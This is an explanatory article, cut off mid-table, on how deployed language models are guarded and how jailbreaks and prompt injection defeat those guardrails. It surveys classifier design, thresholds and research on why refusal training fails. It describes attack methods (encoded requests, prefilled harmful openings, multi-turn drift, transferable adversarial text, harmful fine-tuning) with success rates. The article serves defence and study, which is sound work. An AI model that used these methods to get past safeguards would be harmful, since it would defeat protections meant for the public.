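# Jailbreaking and Prompt Injection in Deployed Language Models

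## How a deployed language model is guarded

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next and adding one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, and have then deployed, which means opened to the public or to paying customers. A model that can explain a chemistry lesson may also be able to help someone make a poison, so companies use guardrails, which are any measures to stop a deployed model from producing certain outputs or taking certain actions. Guardrails sometimes fail, either by accident or because someone attacks them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a deployed model to do what its guardrails were there to stop. A prompt injection is untrusted text in a model's input that the model obeys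 against the instructions of someone with more authority.

Both attacks depend on the fact that a model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens. The system prompt, which usually comes first, holds the developer's instructions. A bank might use it to tell its assistant to discuss only bank accounts. The user's message follows. The input often also includes retrieved content, which is text that neither the developer nor the user wrote for the model, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool. Agents, which are models that can use tools to browse, send email or run code, take in a great deal of it. Special markers show where each part begins, and the model is trained to give the developer's instructions more weight than a stranger's web page. But the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence, whereas ordinary software can keep commands and data in separate channels.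 The model's tendency to prioritize the system prompt is learned in training, and no underlying mechanism enforces it.

### The guardrails in the order a request meets them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its guardrails in some detail, especially those around Claude Fable 5. On 9 June 2026 it launched one model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong guardrails in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity guardrails lifted and was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

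That split is an example of access control, the first guardrail a request meets. Access controls determine who may use which version of a model. By November, organisations could apply for a newer Mythos through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Checking identity first is useful because the text of a request rarely proves who sent it. A security tester hired to attack a company's own network may type the same sentence as a thief. Access controls don't restrict what an admitted user asks for, and they fail when someone steals a customer's login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse in the months before September 2026 involved stolen credentials, which are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for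 abnormal behaviour.

The next safeguard is the input classifier. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow. For example, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. An input classifier can stop an exchange before the model writes anything. But it checks only the request, and a long or disguised request may look harmless until the model begins to reply.

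A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, where the guardrail is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. The same network writes both the helpful answers and the refusals, using everything in the conversation so far, and it can respond in subtler ways than refusing. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's work with ThroughLine, a provider of online crisis support, on how the model should respond to people who talk about self-harm, so that it would not simply shut the conversation down.

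However, the model cannot check most of what users tell it about themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another recent Claude model. It also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. Safety instructions in the Claude.ai website's system prompt improved both its single replies and its longer conversations, so the system prompt can also serve as a guardrail, though a soft one. When a classifier detects mid-conversation that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's system can add instructions to the prompt to steer the reply.

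An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut the reply off partway. In the company's first system, this classifier received only the reply, so it missed harmful replies that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input and output classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then judges the reply in light of it. This worked better than the old pair but used about 50% more computation.

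To reduce the cost, the final version of the system first screens all traffic with a probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the model's internal activations (numbers the network already computes as it generates text). The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. A flag from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the probe can raise many false alarms without users noticing. The two stages together add roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first system. Anthropic built the cybersecurity guardrails of Fable 5.1 on the same two-stage plan.

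All of these guardrails check only the current exchange, so they can miss a harmful project that someone has divided into ordinary-looking tasks and spread over many sessions and accounts. Monitoring after the fact is meant to catch this. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for patterns that only show in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. It can respond with warnings or by closing accounts.

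Monitoring happens too late to stop the first harmful reply, and it requires stored data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who were used to having nothing kept. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and sends automated alerts to the customer's staff. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, The Stack reported.

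Engineers call combining several imperfect guardrails layered defence, or defence in depth. Its value depends on how independently the layers fail. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. If the same disguises work on every layer, one in ten gets past. In Anthropic's tests, the probe and the separate classifier caught partly different things, and the combination had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any system the company had tried. But both layers learned from examples that Anthropic produced, and those examples won't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

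### Four categories of request

Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because much of the work is dual use, meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders. A defender searches a program for flaws to fix them, and an attacker may run the same search. Anthropic therefore trains the classifiers on Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of request.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
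|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it; writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw | Block, until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
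| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; analysing logs; studying for a certificate | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The prohibited category covers work that offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. Some of it has legitimate uses, such as security teams practising how to evade detection, but the company judged the harm too great to make exceptions. The high-risk dual-use category, by contrast, covers work that professionals do every day. Legitimate work differs from crime here in who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier cannot determine from the text. Blocking the whole category and giving approved users access to Mythos returns the decision to access control.

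The border between high and low risk also depends on facts outside the request. Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not have found it, and low-risk otherwise. The same request can therefore move from high to low risk as competing models improve. The border moved within three months, when Anthropic set Fable 5.1 to allow searches for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic kept blocking such searches in compiled binaries, the form in which software ships, because attackers more often have only the binaries.

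### Where to set the threshold

The categories describe what a classifier should do. The classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system blocks a request. A false positive is a harmless request that gets blocked, and a false negative is a harmful one that gets through. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

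When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless ones. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so only 4.7% of the requests it blocks are harmful. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful at the same catch rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless requests.

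Developers aim for rates that low where the subject is narrow. Cunningham and colleagues, whose classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. In a trial on real traffic, their final system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. The classifiers on Fable 5 cover a much wider range of subjects. At launch they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, by Anthropic's early count. This figure is not directly comparable with those from the trial, because a session can contain many requests.

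If a higher threshold in the invented example makes the classifier flag only 0.2% of harmless requests and catch 90% of harmful ones, needless blocks fall from 19,980 to 1,998 and misses rise from 10 to 100. The lower threshold therefore stops 90 more harmful requests but blocks 17,982 more harmless ones, about 200 for each additional harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request could do. Annoying 200 users is justified to stop a request that might help someone grow a pathogen, but not to stop one that might produce a tasteless joke.

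Let B be how bad a needless block is and M how bad a miss is. If the score is an accurate probability of harm, the developer should block a request whenever its score exceeds B / (B + M). If a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is 1/201, or about half a percent. The system then blocks requests that are 99% likely to be harmless, which is correct given how the developer weighs the two errors. These requests make up what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks in order to miss fewer harmful ones. This margin includes much of the low-risk dual-use category and some of the benign one.

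Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the model a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that so it could release the model's other abilities widely. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension of more than two weeks, it had an additional classifier against one reported bypass, and its safeguards raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

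A developer can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When a classifier on Fable 5 fires, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This lowers B in the rule, which justifies a lower threshold. Even so, Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

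Moving a classifier's threshold trades false alarms against misses, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. When Fable 5 launched, almost all biology questions were blocked, even those about interpreting lab results. Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85% in testing. The announcement is less specific about misses, stating that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. In cybersecurity, Axios reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic still kept a wider margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5, because the newer model was more capable in this area and a miss could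 do more damage.

The invented example overstates the classifier's protection because it treats the 1,000 harmful requests as a fixed set. In practice, a person whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring can detect a run of blocked requests from one account, so even a service with a very accurate classifier has reason to watch whole accounts.

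## What a jailbreak is, and why refusal training gives way

The word "jailbreak" came to language models from phones. It may have started with Unix, an operating system that can confine a program to one part of a computer's files, which programmers called a jail. It took on its modern meaning after Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and owners began removing the limits Apple had built into it. Owners of game consoles did the same, and in 2011 Sony sued the programmer George Hotz for jailbreaking the PlayStation 3. These people altered the software on a device, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually only sends it text, which leaves the model and its guardrails unchanged for the next user.

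### The definition and its hard cases

A result counts as a jailbreak if the developer had a guardrail meant to stop it, the system was able to produce it, and input alone brought it out. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, treat the guardrail as a provider's promise that the model will refuse some kinds of request, and a jailbreak as a user's attempt to make the model break that promise. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak as any attempt, successful or not, to elicit a "restricted behavior", meaning one that the developer has trained the model to avoid. That is too broad for a deployed service, because every blocked request would count as a jailbreak. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, require that someone designed the prompt to elicit the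 behaviour, which excludes failures that nobody intended.

The first condition excludes harmful answers that nobody tried to block. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice on a subject its developer never considered, the policy has a gap, but no guardrail has failed. The same output can be a jailbreak of one product and not of another. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them. A company that had instructed its assistant to keep its system prompt secret would consider revealing it a breach.

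Outsiders may find this condition hard to judge because it depends on what the developer meant to block. Shortly after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it by prompting alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders can check such claims against the list of blocked and permitted uses that Anthropic published the following month, although the company can revise it.

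Altering a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fails the third condition. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available model from Meta, on harmful examples. After six updates, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Researchers often call this jailbreaking too, but it removes the guardrail instead of getting past it, and it needs different defences. A provider can keep its weights private and inspect any training data that customers upload, but neither helps against a cleverly worded message. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat users who can only send queries and users who can customise the model as separate classes of attacker.

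Using a stolen account fails the same condition. If a thief logs in as an approved Mythos customer and asks for an exploit, the model supplies what it would have supplied to the real customer. Access control failed at the login page. The attack would become a jailbreak if the thief then worded a request to get something that even the real customer was barred from having.

If a disguised request fools the input classifier but the model declines it, the attacker has not jailbroken the system, because the forbidden output never appeared. The same is true if the model begins a harmful reply and the output classifier cuts it off. Helm and colleagues follow this logic when they score attacks, counting a block by the provider as a refusal. A developer still needs to know about these partial failures, because they leave the system dependent on its remaining layers of defense.

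The hardest case is a compliant answer that is false, such as a confident reply to a request for a poison recipe that gives one that would not work. Wei and colleagues would count this as a success for the attacker because they checked only whether answers were on topic, not whether they were accurate, though they noted that the answers often seemed informative. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) used a judge that scores how helpful the answer is, partly because earlier work had found that jailbreaks can make a model less capable.

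Whether a false recipe counts as a jailbreak depends on what the guardrail was for. Refusal training is usually meant to stop the model from attempting the recipe at all, so even a useless attempt shows that the guardrail failed. But if the second condition requires a working recipe, a model that can't produce one can't meet that condition. It is therefore clearest to count the false answer as a jailbreak of the refusal and to judge separately how much it helped the attacker. That help, called capability gain or uplift, may be zero.

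### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests within the safety margin, or occasionally the ambiguous requests beyond it, but not the harmful behaviour the classifiers exist to prevent. An example is getting Fable 5 to find a software flaw that ordinary tools would also find. This meets all three conditions because Anthropic deliberately blocked the request, even though the answer was probably harmless. A larger safety margin makes minor jailbreaks more likely because it blocks more harmless answers.

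A narrow harmful jailbreak brings out one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually rates such jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker who needs several kinds of help gets only one. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with one technique, so it is more likely to help with every step of an attack.

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic classed all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor and knew of no universal one. It expected people to find more jailbreaks of every kind, except perhaps universal ones, and wrote that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Earlier that month, it had described the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it as either "entirely benign responses" or minor findings. Anthropic had an obvious interest in judging the jailbreaks minor. Its assessments also cover only what people had reported, and an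 attacker who found a universal jailbreak would have little reason to report it.

Research papers often use "universal" in a slightly different sense, for a single piece of text that works when attached to many requests. The text's ability to work on other models is a separate property, called transfer.

### Competing objectives

Most published explanations of jailbreaks concern refusal training, and they are incomplete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons refusal training fails as "insufficiently understood" and treats the best-known account as a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues gave that account in 2023, proposing two causes and testing them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3.

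The first cause is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, for instance by including an innocent-looking instruction about the form of the answer that is hard to follow while refusing. Training has taught the model both to follow harmless instructions and not to help with harm, so its response depends on how strongly training instilled each.

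The conflict is visible in the training objective itself. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on whose training method GPT-4 was based. In simplified form, its training maximised

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at continuing ordinary text)

where the reward is high for answers that people prefer, and β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The second and third terms keep the model fluent and stop it from chasing the reward into nonsense. They also mean that every change made for safety has a price. A larger model trained on the same formula faces the same trade-off, so Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not remove this cause.

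To test the idea, the researchers took 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety tests and compared attacks with controls. On GPT-4, an instruction that made refusal awkward drew harmful answers to 7 requests (22%), compared with 2 (6%) for a version that was easier to reconcile with refusing. A second kind of instruction drew harmful answers to 8 requests (25%), and to none when the researchers reversed its meaning. Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers under the first kind of instruction, but gave them to 5 requests (16%) under the second. The controls make it likely that the conflict between instruction and refusal caused the harmful answers, but the samples are small and the effect varied between models.

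Developers responded by training models against known attacks. Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4. But it also refused a harmless request in the same form, and at least one other attack still worked for each of the 32 harmful requests. The training had taught it to avoid a style of request without settling which objective should take priority. Wei and colleagues suggested bringing human values into the first stage of training, when the model learns language, instead of adding them afterwards.

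*SafeDialBench* (2025), a later test of safety in long conversations, links different families of attack to different conflicts between safety and a model's other habits. One family sets following instructions against safety, and another exploits the model's tendency to stay in character. A model's resistance to one family was a poor predictor of its resistance to the others. *SafeDialBench* concluded that a single defence was unlikely to cover them all, which is consistent with what happened with Claude v1.3.

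### Mismatched generalisation

The second cause that Wei and colleagues proposed is mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from an enormous and varied body of text, then learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may understand harmful requests in forms that it has not learned to refuse. If nearly all the safety examples are ordinary questions in common languages, the model may answer a harmful question when it is put in an unusual form.

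The clearest evidence comes from a comparison of two OpenAI models, in which the stronger model was more vulnerable to disguised requests because it understood more of them. When Wei and colleagues disguised the 32 harmful requests with a text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. It gave unclear replies to 91% and harmful answers to 3%. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34%, although it answered only 3% of the same requests in plain language.

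Adding the missing forms to the safety training works for those forms, but each new model can understand others that nobody has listed. Wei and colleagues therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is a problem for classifiers, because developers make them smaller than the main model to save money, and a classifier can't flag a disguised request that it can't decode. The activation probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic partly addresses this by drawing on the large model's understanding of the request, but it still has to be trained to recognize signs of harm in the model's activations.

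The problem Wei and colleagues found persists in newer models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) again reports that safety training on limited data overfits to the patterns in that data and fails on attacks that don't match them. The 2025 taxonomy refines the idea by describing which domains of language each stage of training covered, so that developers can look for gaps between the stages. This could help them decide what safety data to collect next, but the taxonomy can only include domains that somebody thought to check.

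### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation describe which inputs get past refusal training. Qi and colleagues studied how that training changes a model's answers, and found that it mostly changes the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

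P(harmful answer) = P(harmful first token) × P(the rest, given that first token)

Suppose that before refusal training the two factors are 0.6 and 0.9, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.54. Training could reduce the first factor to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged. The probability would then fall to 0.0009, and the model would look safe in ordinary tests. But the knowledge needed for the rest of the answer would still be there. If something else gets the harmful answer started, the model will continue it nine times out of ten.

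Qi and colleagues found several signs that real models had learned this shortcut. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time. The researchers then added a refusal phrase to the start of the base model's answers. This model had no refusal training, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. It could appear fairly safe when given the start of a refusal because refusals in ordinary text are seldom followed by compliance.

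They also measured how much refusal training had changed the model's predictions at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so deep in a harmful answer the safety-trained model predicted nearly the same words as the base model. When the researchers started the model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

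This also explains why a little further training undid the refusals. That training most changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens, where most of the safety training had its effect. When Qi and colleagues limited how far further training could move those predictions, the success rate of one such attack on the Llama model fell from 88.9% to 4.6%. The model could still learn ordinary tasks about as well as before.

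#### Why training stops at the surface

Two features of the training data encourage the shortcut. People who write example answers don't start giving dangerous instructions and then change their minds, so the examples never show how to recover from a harmful opening. When the model learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon begins nearly all of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after a harmful opening.

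Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how models learn. They call a model's tendency to continue in the direction it has already taken "autoregressive consistency". Once a refusal has begun, even the base model can predict most of what follows. Training adjusts a model according to its errors, so the model learns little from tokens it already predicts well, and most of the learning happens in the refusal's opening words.

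Their proof makes this exact for an idealised model. The gradient at a given position determines how strongly training can change the model's prediction there. If the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, that gradient is smaller than C√(2ε) for some constant C. This limit is 0.2C when ε = 0.02, and it approaches zero as the model becomes more certain.

Real models' predictions are less certain than this. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then settled around 0.5. They call that high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, but at that value the formula gives a limit of C, which rules out very little. The measurements therefore support the direction of the argument, but the theorem itself applies to more predictable text than real refusals. *Rethinking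 Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also found that the training signal weakens at later positions. It describes the result as unfinished learning and proposes further training to complete it.

#### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to repair the weakness by training the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They made 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse from the start in half of the training cases, and after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the other half. They also included harmless requests paired with the model's original answers to keep the model useful.

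| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer already begun, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful answer already begun, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically generated adversarial text, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automatically generated adversarial text, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
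| Altered sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The repair reduced ordinary usefulness only slightly. Judges preferred the repaired model to an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the repair. Resistance improved most against attacks that resembled the new training examples. Attacks using automatically generated text still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. The experiment used one small model that was already old by 2026, so it is better evidence of why refusal training fails than of how well a current product would resist attacks.

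*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of a model's training examples also made refusals deeper. Across three models, the total suppression of unsafe text was about three times as large as with a standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also resisted attacks on the opening words better, which supports the idea that their refusals had been too shallow.

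Lyu and colleagues argue that a model can refuse properly for many tokens and still turn to harmful content if something later pushes it that way. Training that protects the first 100 tokens does not teach the model what to do at the 200th. They propose a form of adversarial training that repeatedly searches, for each harmful request, for the partial answer from which the current model is most likely to continue with harm, and then trains the model to return to refusing from there. A simplified version, which chose the worst of several random positions, improved resistance to failures in the middle of an answer and remained competitive against several common attacks. They present it as a first step.

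*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its experiments suggest that a model's internal state continues to register harmful content deep into an answer, even while the model is writing it. This signal is clearest when the system inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and it becomes easier to detect as the answer gets longer. A system could insert the marker from time to time, read the state and stop the answer if it detects harm. On this view, the model still has information about harm in the middle of an answer, but training has failed to connect that information to what the model writes next.

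*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety decision near the start of the answer but replaces the stock refusal with a short assessment of the request, followed by an explicit decision that controls the rest. In its tests, the changes made by training were spread over the assessment and peaked around the decision, instead of concentrating in the first few tokens. An attacker would have to influence the assessment, not just an opening phrase. The answer still depends on one decision, which is harder to get right when the harmful purpose is spread over a long conversation, the setting the method was designed for.

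### Drift over many turns

Many guardrails work best when a single message makes the harmful purpose plain, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) observes. In a longer conversation, each message can look reasonable given the previous ones while the subject gradually moves towards something the model would refuse if asked directly.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects a model's internal state. They studied a Llama model and a version of it with a defence called circuit breakers. This defence trains the model to represent harmful content with a very different pattern of internal activations from the original, which disrupts its ability to continue. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell harmful from harmless content in these representations. The classifiers were more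 than 99% accurate on single-turn examples they had not seen before.

The researchers then kept the final harmful answer the same and varied only how much of the preceding conversation the model received. As they added more of the conversation, the classifiers labeled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and the biggest drop usually came with the first added turn. Because the answer never changed, the history must have changed how the model represented it. Removing the markers that separate one speaker from the other made almost no difference, so the accumulated content seems to matter more than the number of turns. The detailed analysis used five conversations, all with versions of one model.

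This helps explain why the circuit breakers did not carry over to conversations. Their developers had reported that unseen single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. In automated tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, 54.2% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. The two studies used different requests, and the multi-turn attacker could go back and try again up to ten times. The automated judge also made mistakes, which is why the researchers carried out the five conversations by hand. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and the internal measurements also indicate that the defence had learned to recognise harm as it appears in single messages.

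Other benchmarks found that resistance declines as conversations continue. In *SafeDialBench*, safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then dropped sharply. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims, and found that the multi-turn attacks' advantage grew with the number of turns. Attack success rose by as much as 44.8% in six-turn conversations for the kinds of harm that models resisted best in a single message.

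Part of this advantage may come from having more chances. *MT-JailBench* points out that published comparisons often give one method more turns than another, or let it restart from many plans. The benchmark therefore compares five existing methods with the same limits on turns, retries and plans. The experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues avoids the problem because it measures one fixed answer instead of counting successes.

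Drift can also affect the character a model adopts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely it matches its usual assistant persona. In the case studies, models drifted from this persona after a single jailbreak, after slow escalation by the user, and sometimes in emotional conversations where nobody was trying to cause a failure. The paper proposes activation capping, which prevents the activations from moving too far along this direction while the model is running. When the researchers replayed the conversations with the same user messages, capping reduced the harmful behaviour. This comparison isolates the effect of the cap well, but a real user would have reacted to the changed replies.

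Training on single messages cannot teach a model to detect a pattern that only appears across several. *SafeDialBench* recommends that defences examine the whole conversation instead of filtering each turn. The exchange classifier described by Cunningham and colleagues does part of this because it evaluates a reply together with the request, but both could look ordinary if the conversation drifts slowly enough.

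### Transfer between models

A jailbreak developed on one model sometimes works on another that the attacker has never studied. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines this transferability as a prompt's ability to bring out harmful behaviour in a model it wasn't made for, even if the two models differ in design or training data. Transferability matters because anyone can develop a jailbreak on an openly available model, without a company watching for blocked requests, and then try it on other models.

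Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave the first well-known demonstration with automatically generated text. They developed adversarial text using small open models, then added it to 388 harmful requests to commercial ones. These are their success rates, now mainly of historical interest:

| Commercial model in 2023 | Request alone | With one adversarial text | With any of several texts |
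|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as answered if any of the texts worked, so it measures what a persistent attacker could do, not how reliable any one text was. The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, are also higher because the researchers counted the worst of eight replies. The texts did not transfer reliably to every model. Claude 2 resisted nearly all of them, although Claude 1 did not. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models the researchers used, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

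Angell and colleagues tested that kind of explanation. They ran 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests on 20 open models, sampling ten answers each time. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts closest to it in each model's representations and calculated how much the two models' lists overlapped. Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, strong jailbreaks always transferred well when the two models were very similar. They also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so high similarity was sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary.

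This correlation could arise because similar models often come from the same company and received the same safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore trained some models to imitate harmless answers from other companies' models. The models' internal representations became more similar, and jailbreaks transferred between them more often, even though the training included no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues conclude that gaps in safety training cannot fully explain jailbreaks, which also exploit flaws in how models represent text. This finding qualifies mismatched generalisation but doesn't refute it, because two models that represent language in the same way may also fail to extend their refusals to the same unusual inputs.

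Of the training changes, the recovery training by Qi and colleagues bears most directly on these attacks. They tested it against adversarial text generated with Zou and colleagues' method, which tries to make a model begin its answer by agreeing. Deeper refusals roughly halved the method's success on one test set and cut it by more than two-thirds on the other. These attacks targeted the model directly rather than being transferred from another, but they exploit the same weakness. Zou and colleagues had doubted that repairs of this kind would be enough. In image recognition, a decade of work on similar attacks had produced defences that developers seldom used, because they were slow, made the systems less accurate and usually stopped only the kinds of attack they were built for.

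Transfer can also help defenders. Jailbreaks made for large models often work on much smaller ones, so the draft-model study proposes using small models to examine a request before the large model answers it. In one of its examples, the same prompt worked on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) and on a model from a different family, OPT, with only 125 million. Small models take little compute to run, and an unsafe reply from one is a warning about the request. But a small model that doesn't understand a disguised request won't respond to it harmfully, so it gives no warning. Wei and colleagues found the same limit with encoded text.

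Defences can transfer as well. Helm and colleagues compared 82 models from 24 providers by how they answered a shared set of questions. Models that gave similar answers tended to have similar weaknesses, and even answers to harmless questions helped predict how vulnerable a model was. The researchers then added to each model's input the protective text that had worked best on a similar model. This worked slightly but measurably better than using the defence from another model by the same provider. Defences developed on three well-chosen models were enough for the whole group.

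## When guardrails fail with no attacker

The three conditions for a jailbreak don't include the user's intent. Suppose two people get the same dangerous answer from a chatbot, one after trying to extract it for a week and the other after asking an ordinary question at the end of a long conversation. Their intent matters for judging them, but the guardrail was meant to prevent that answer, so it failed both times.

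The word "jailbreak" suggests a deliberate attempt, so an unintended guardrail failure is better called an "accidental bypass." The term also covers failures that begin outside any conversation, for example when a company trains a model on new material and unknowingly weakens its refusals.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Companies often adapt a general model to their own work by training it further on their own examples, which engineers call fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether this damages refusals even when the examples are harmless. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2024 study of shallow refusals.) They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They put the requests to two models before and after fine-tuning on public collections of ordinary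 instructions and answers. GPT-4 then scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5. These are the shares of replies that received a 5:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
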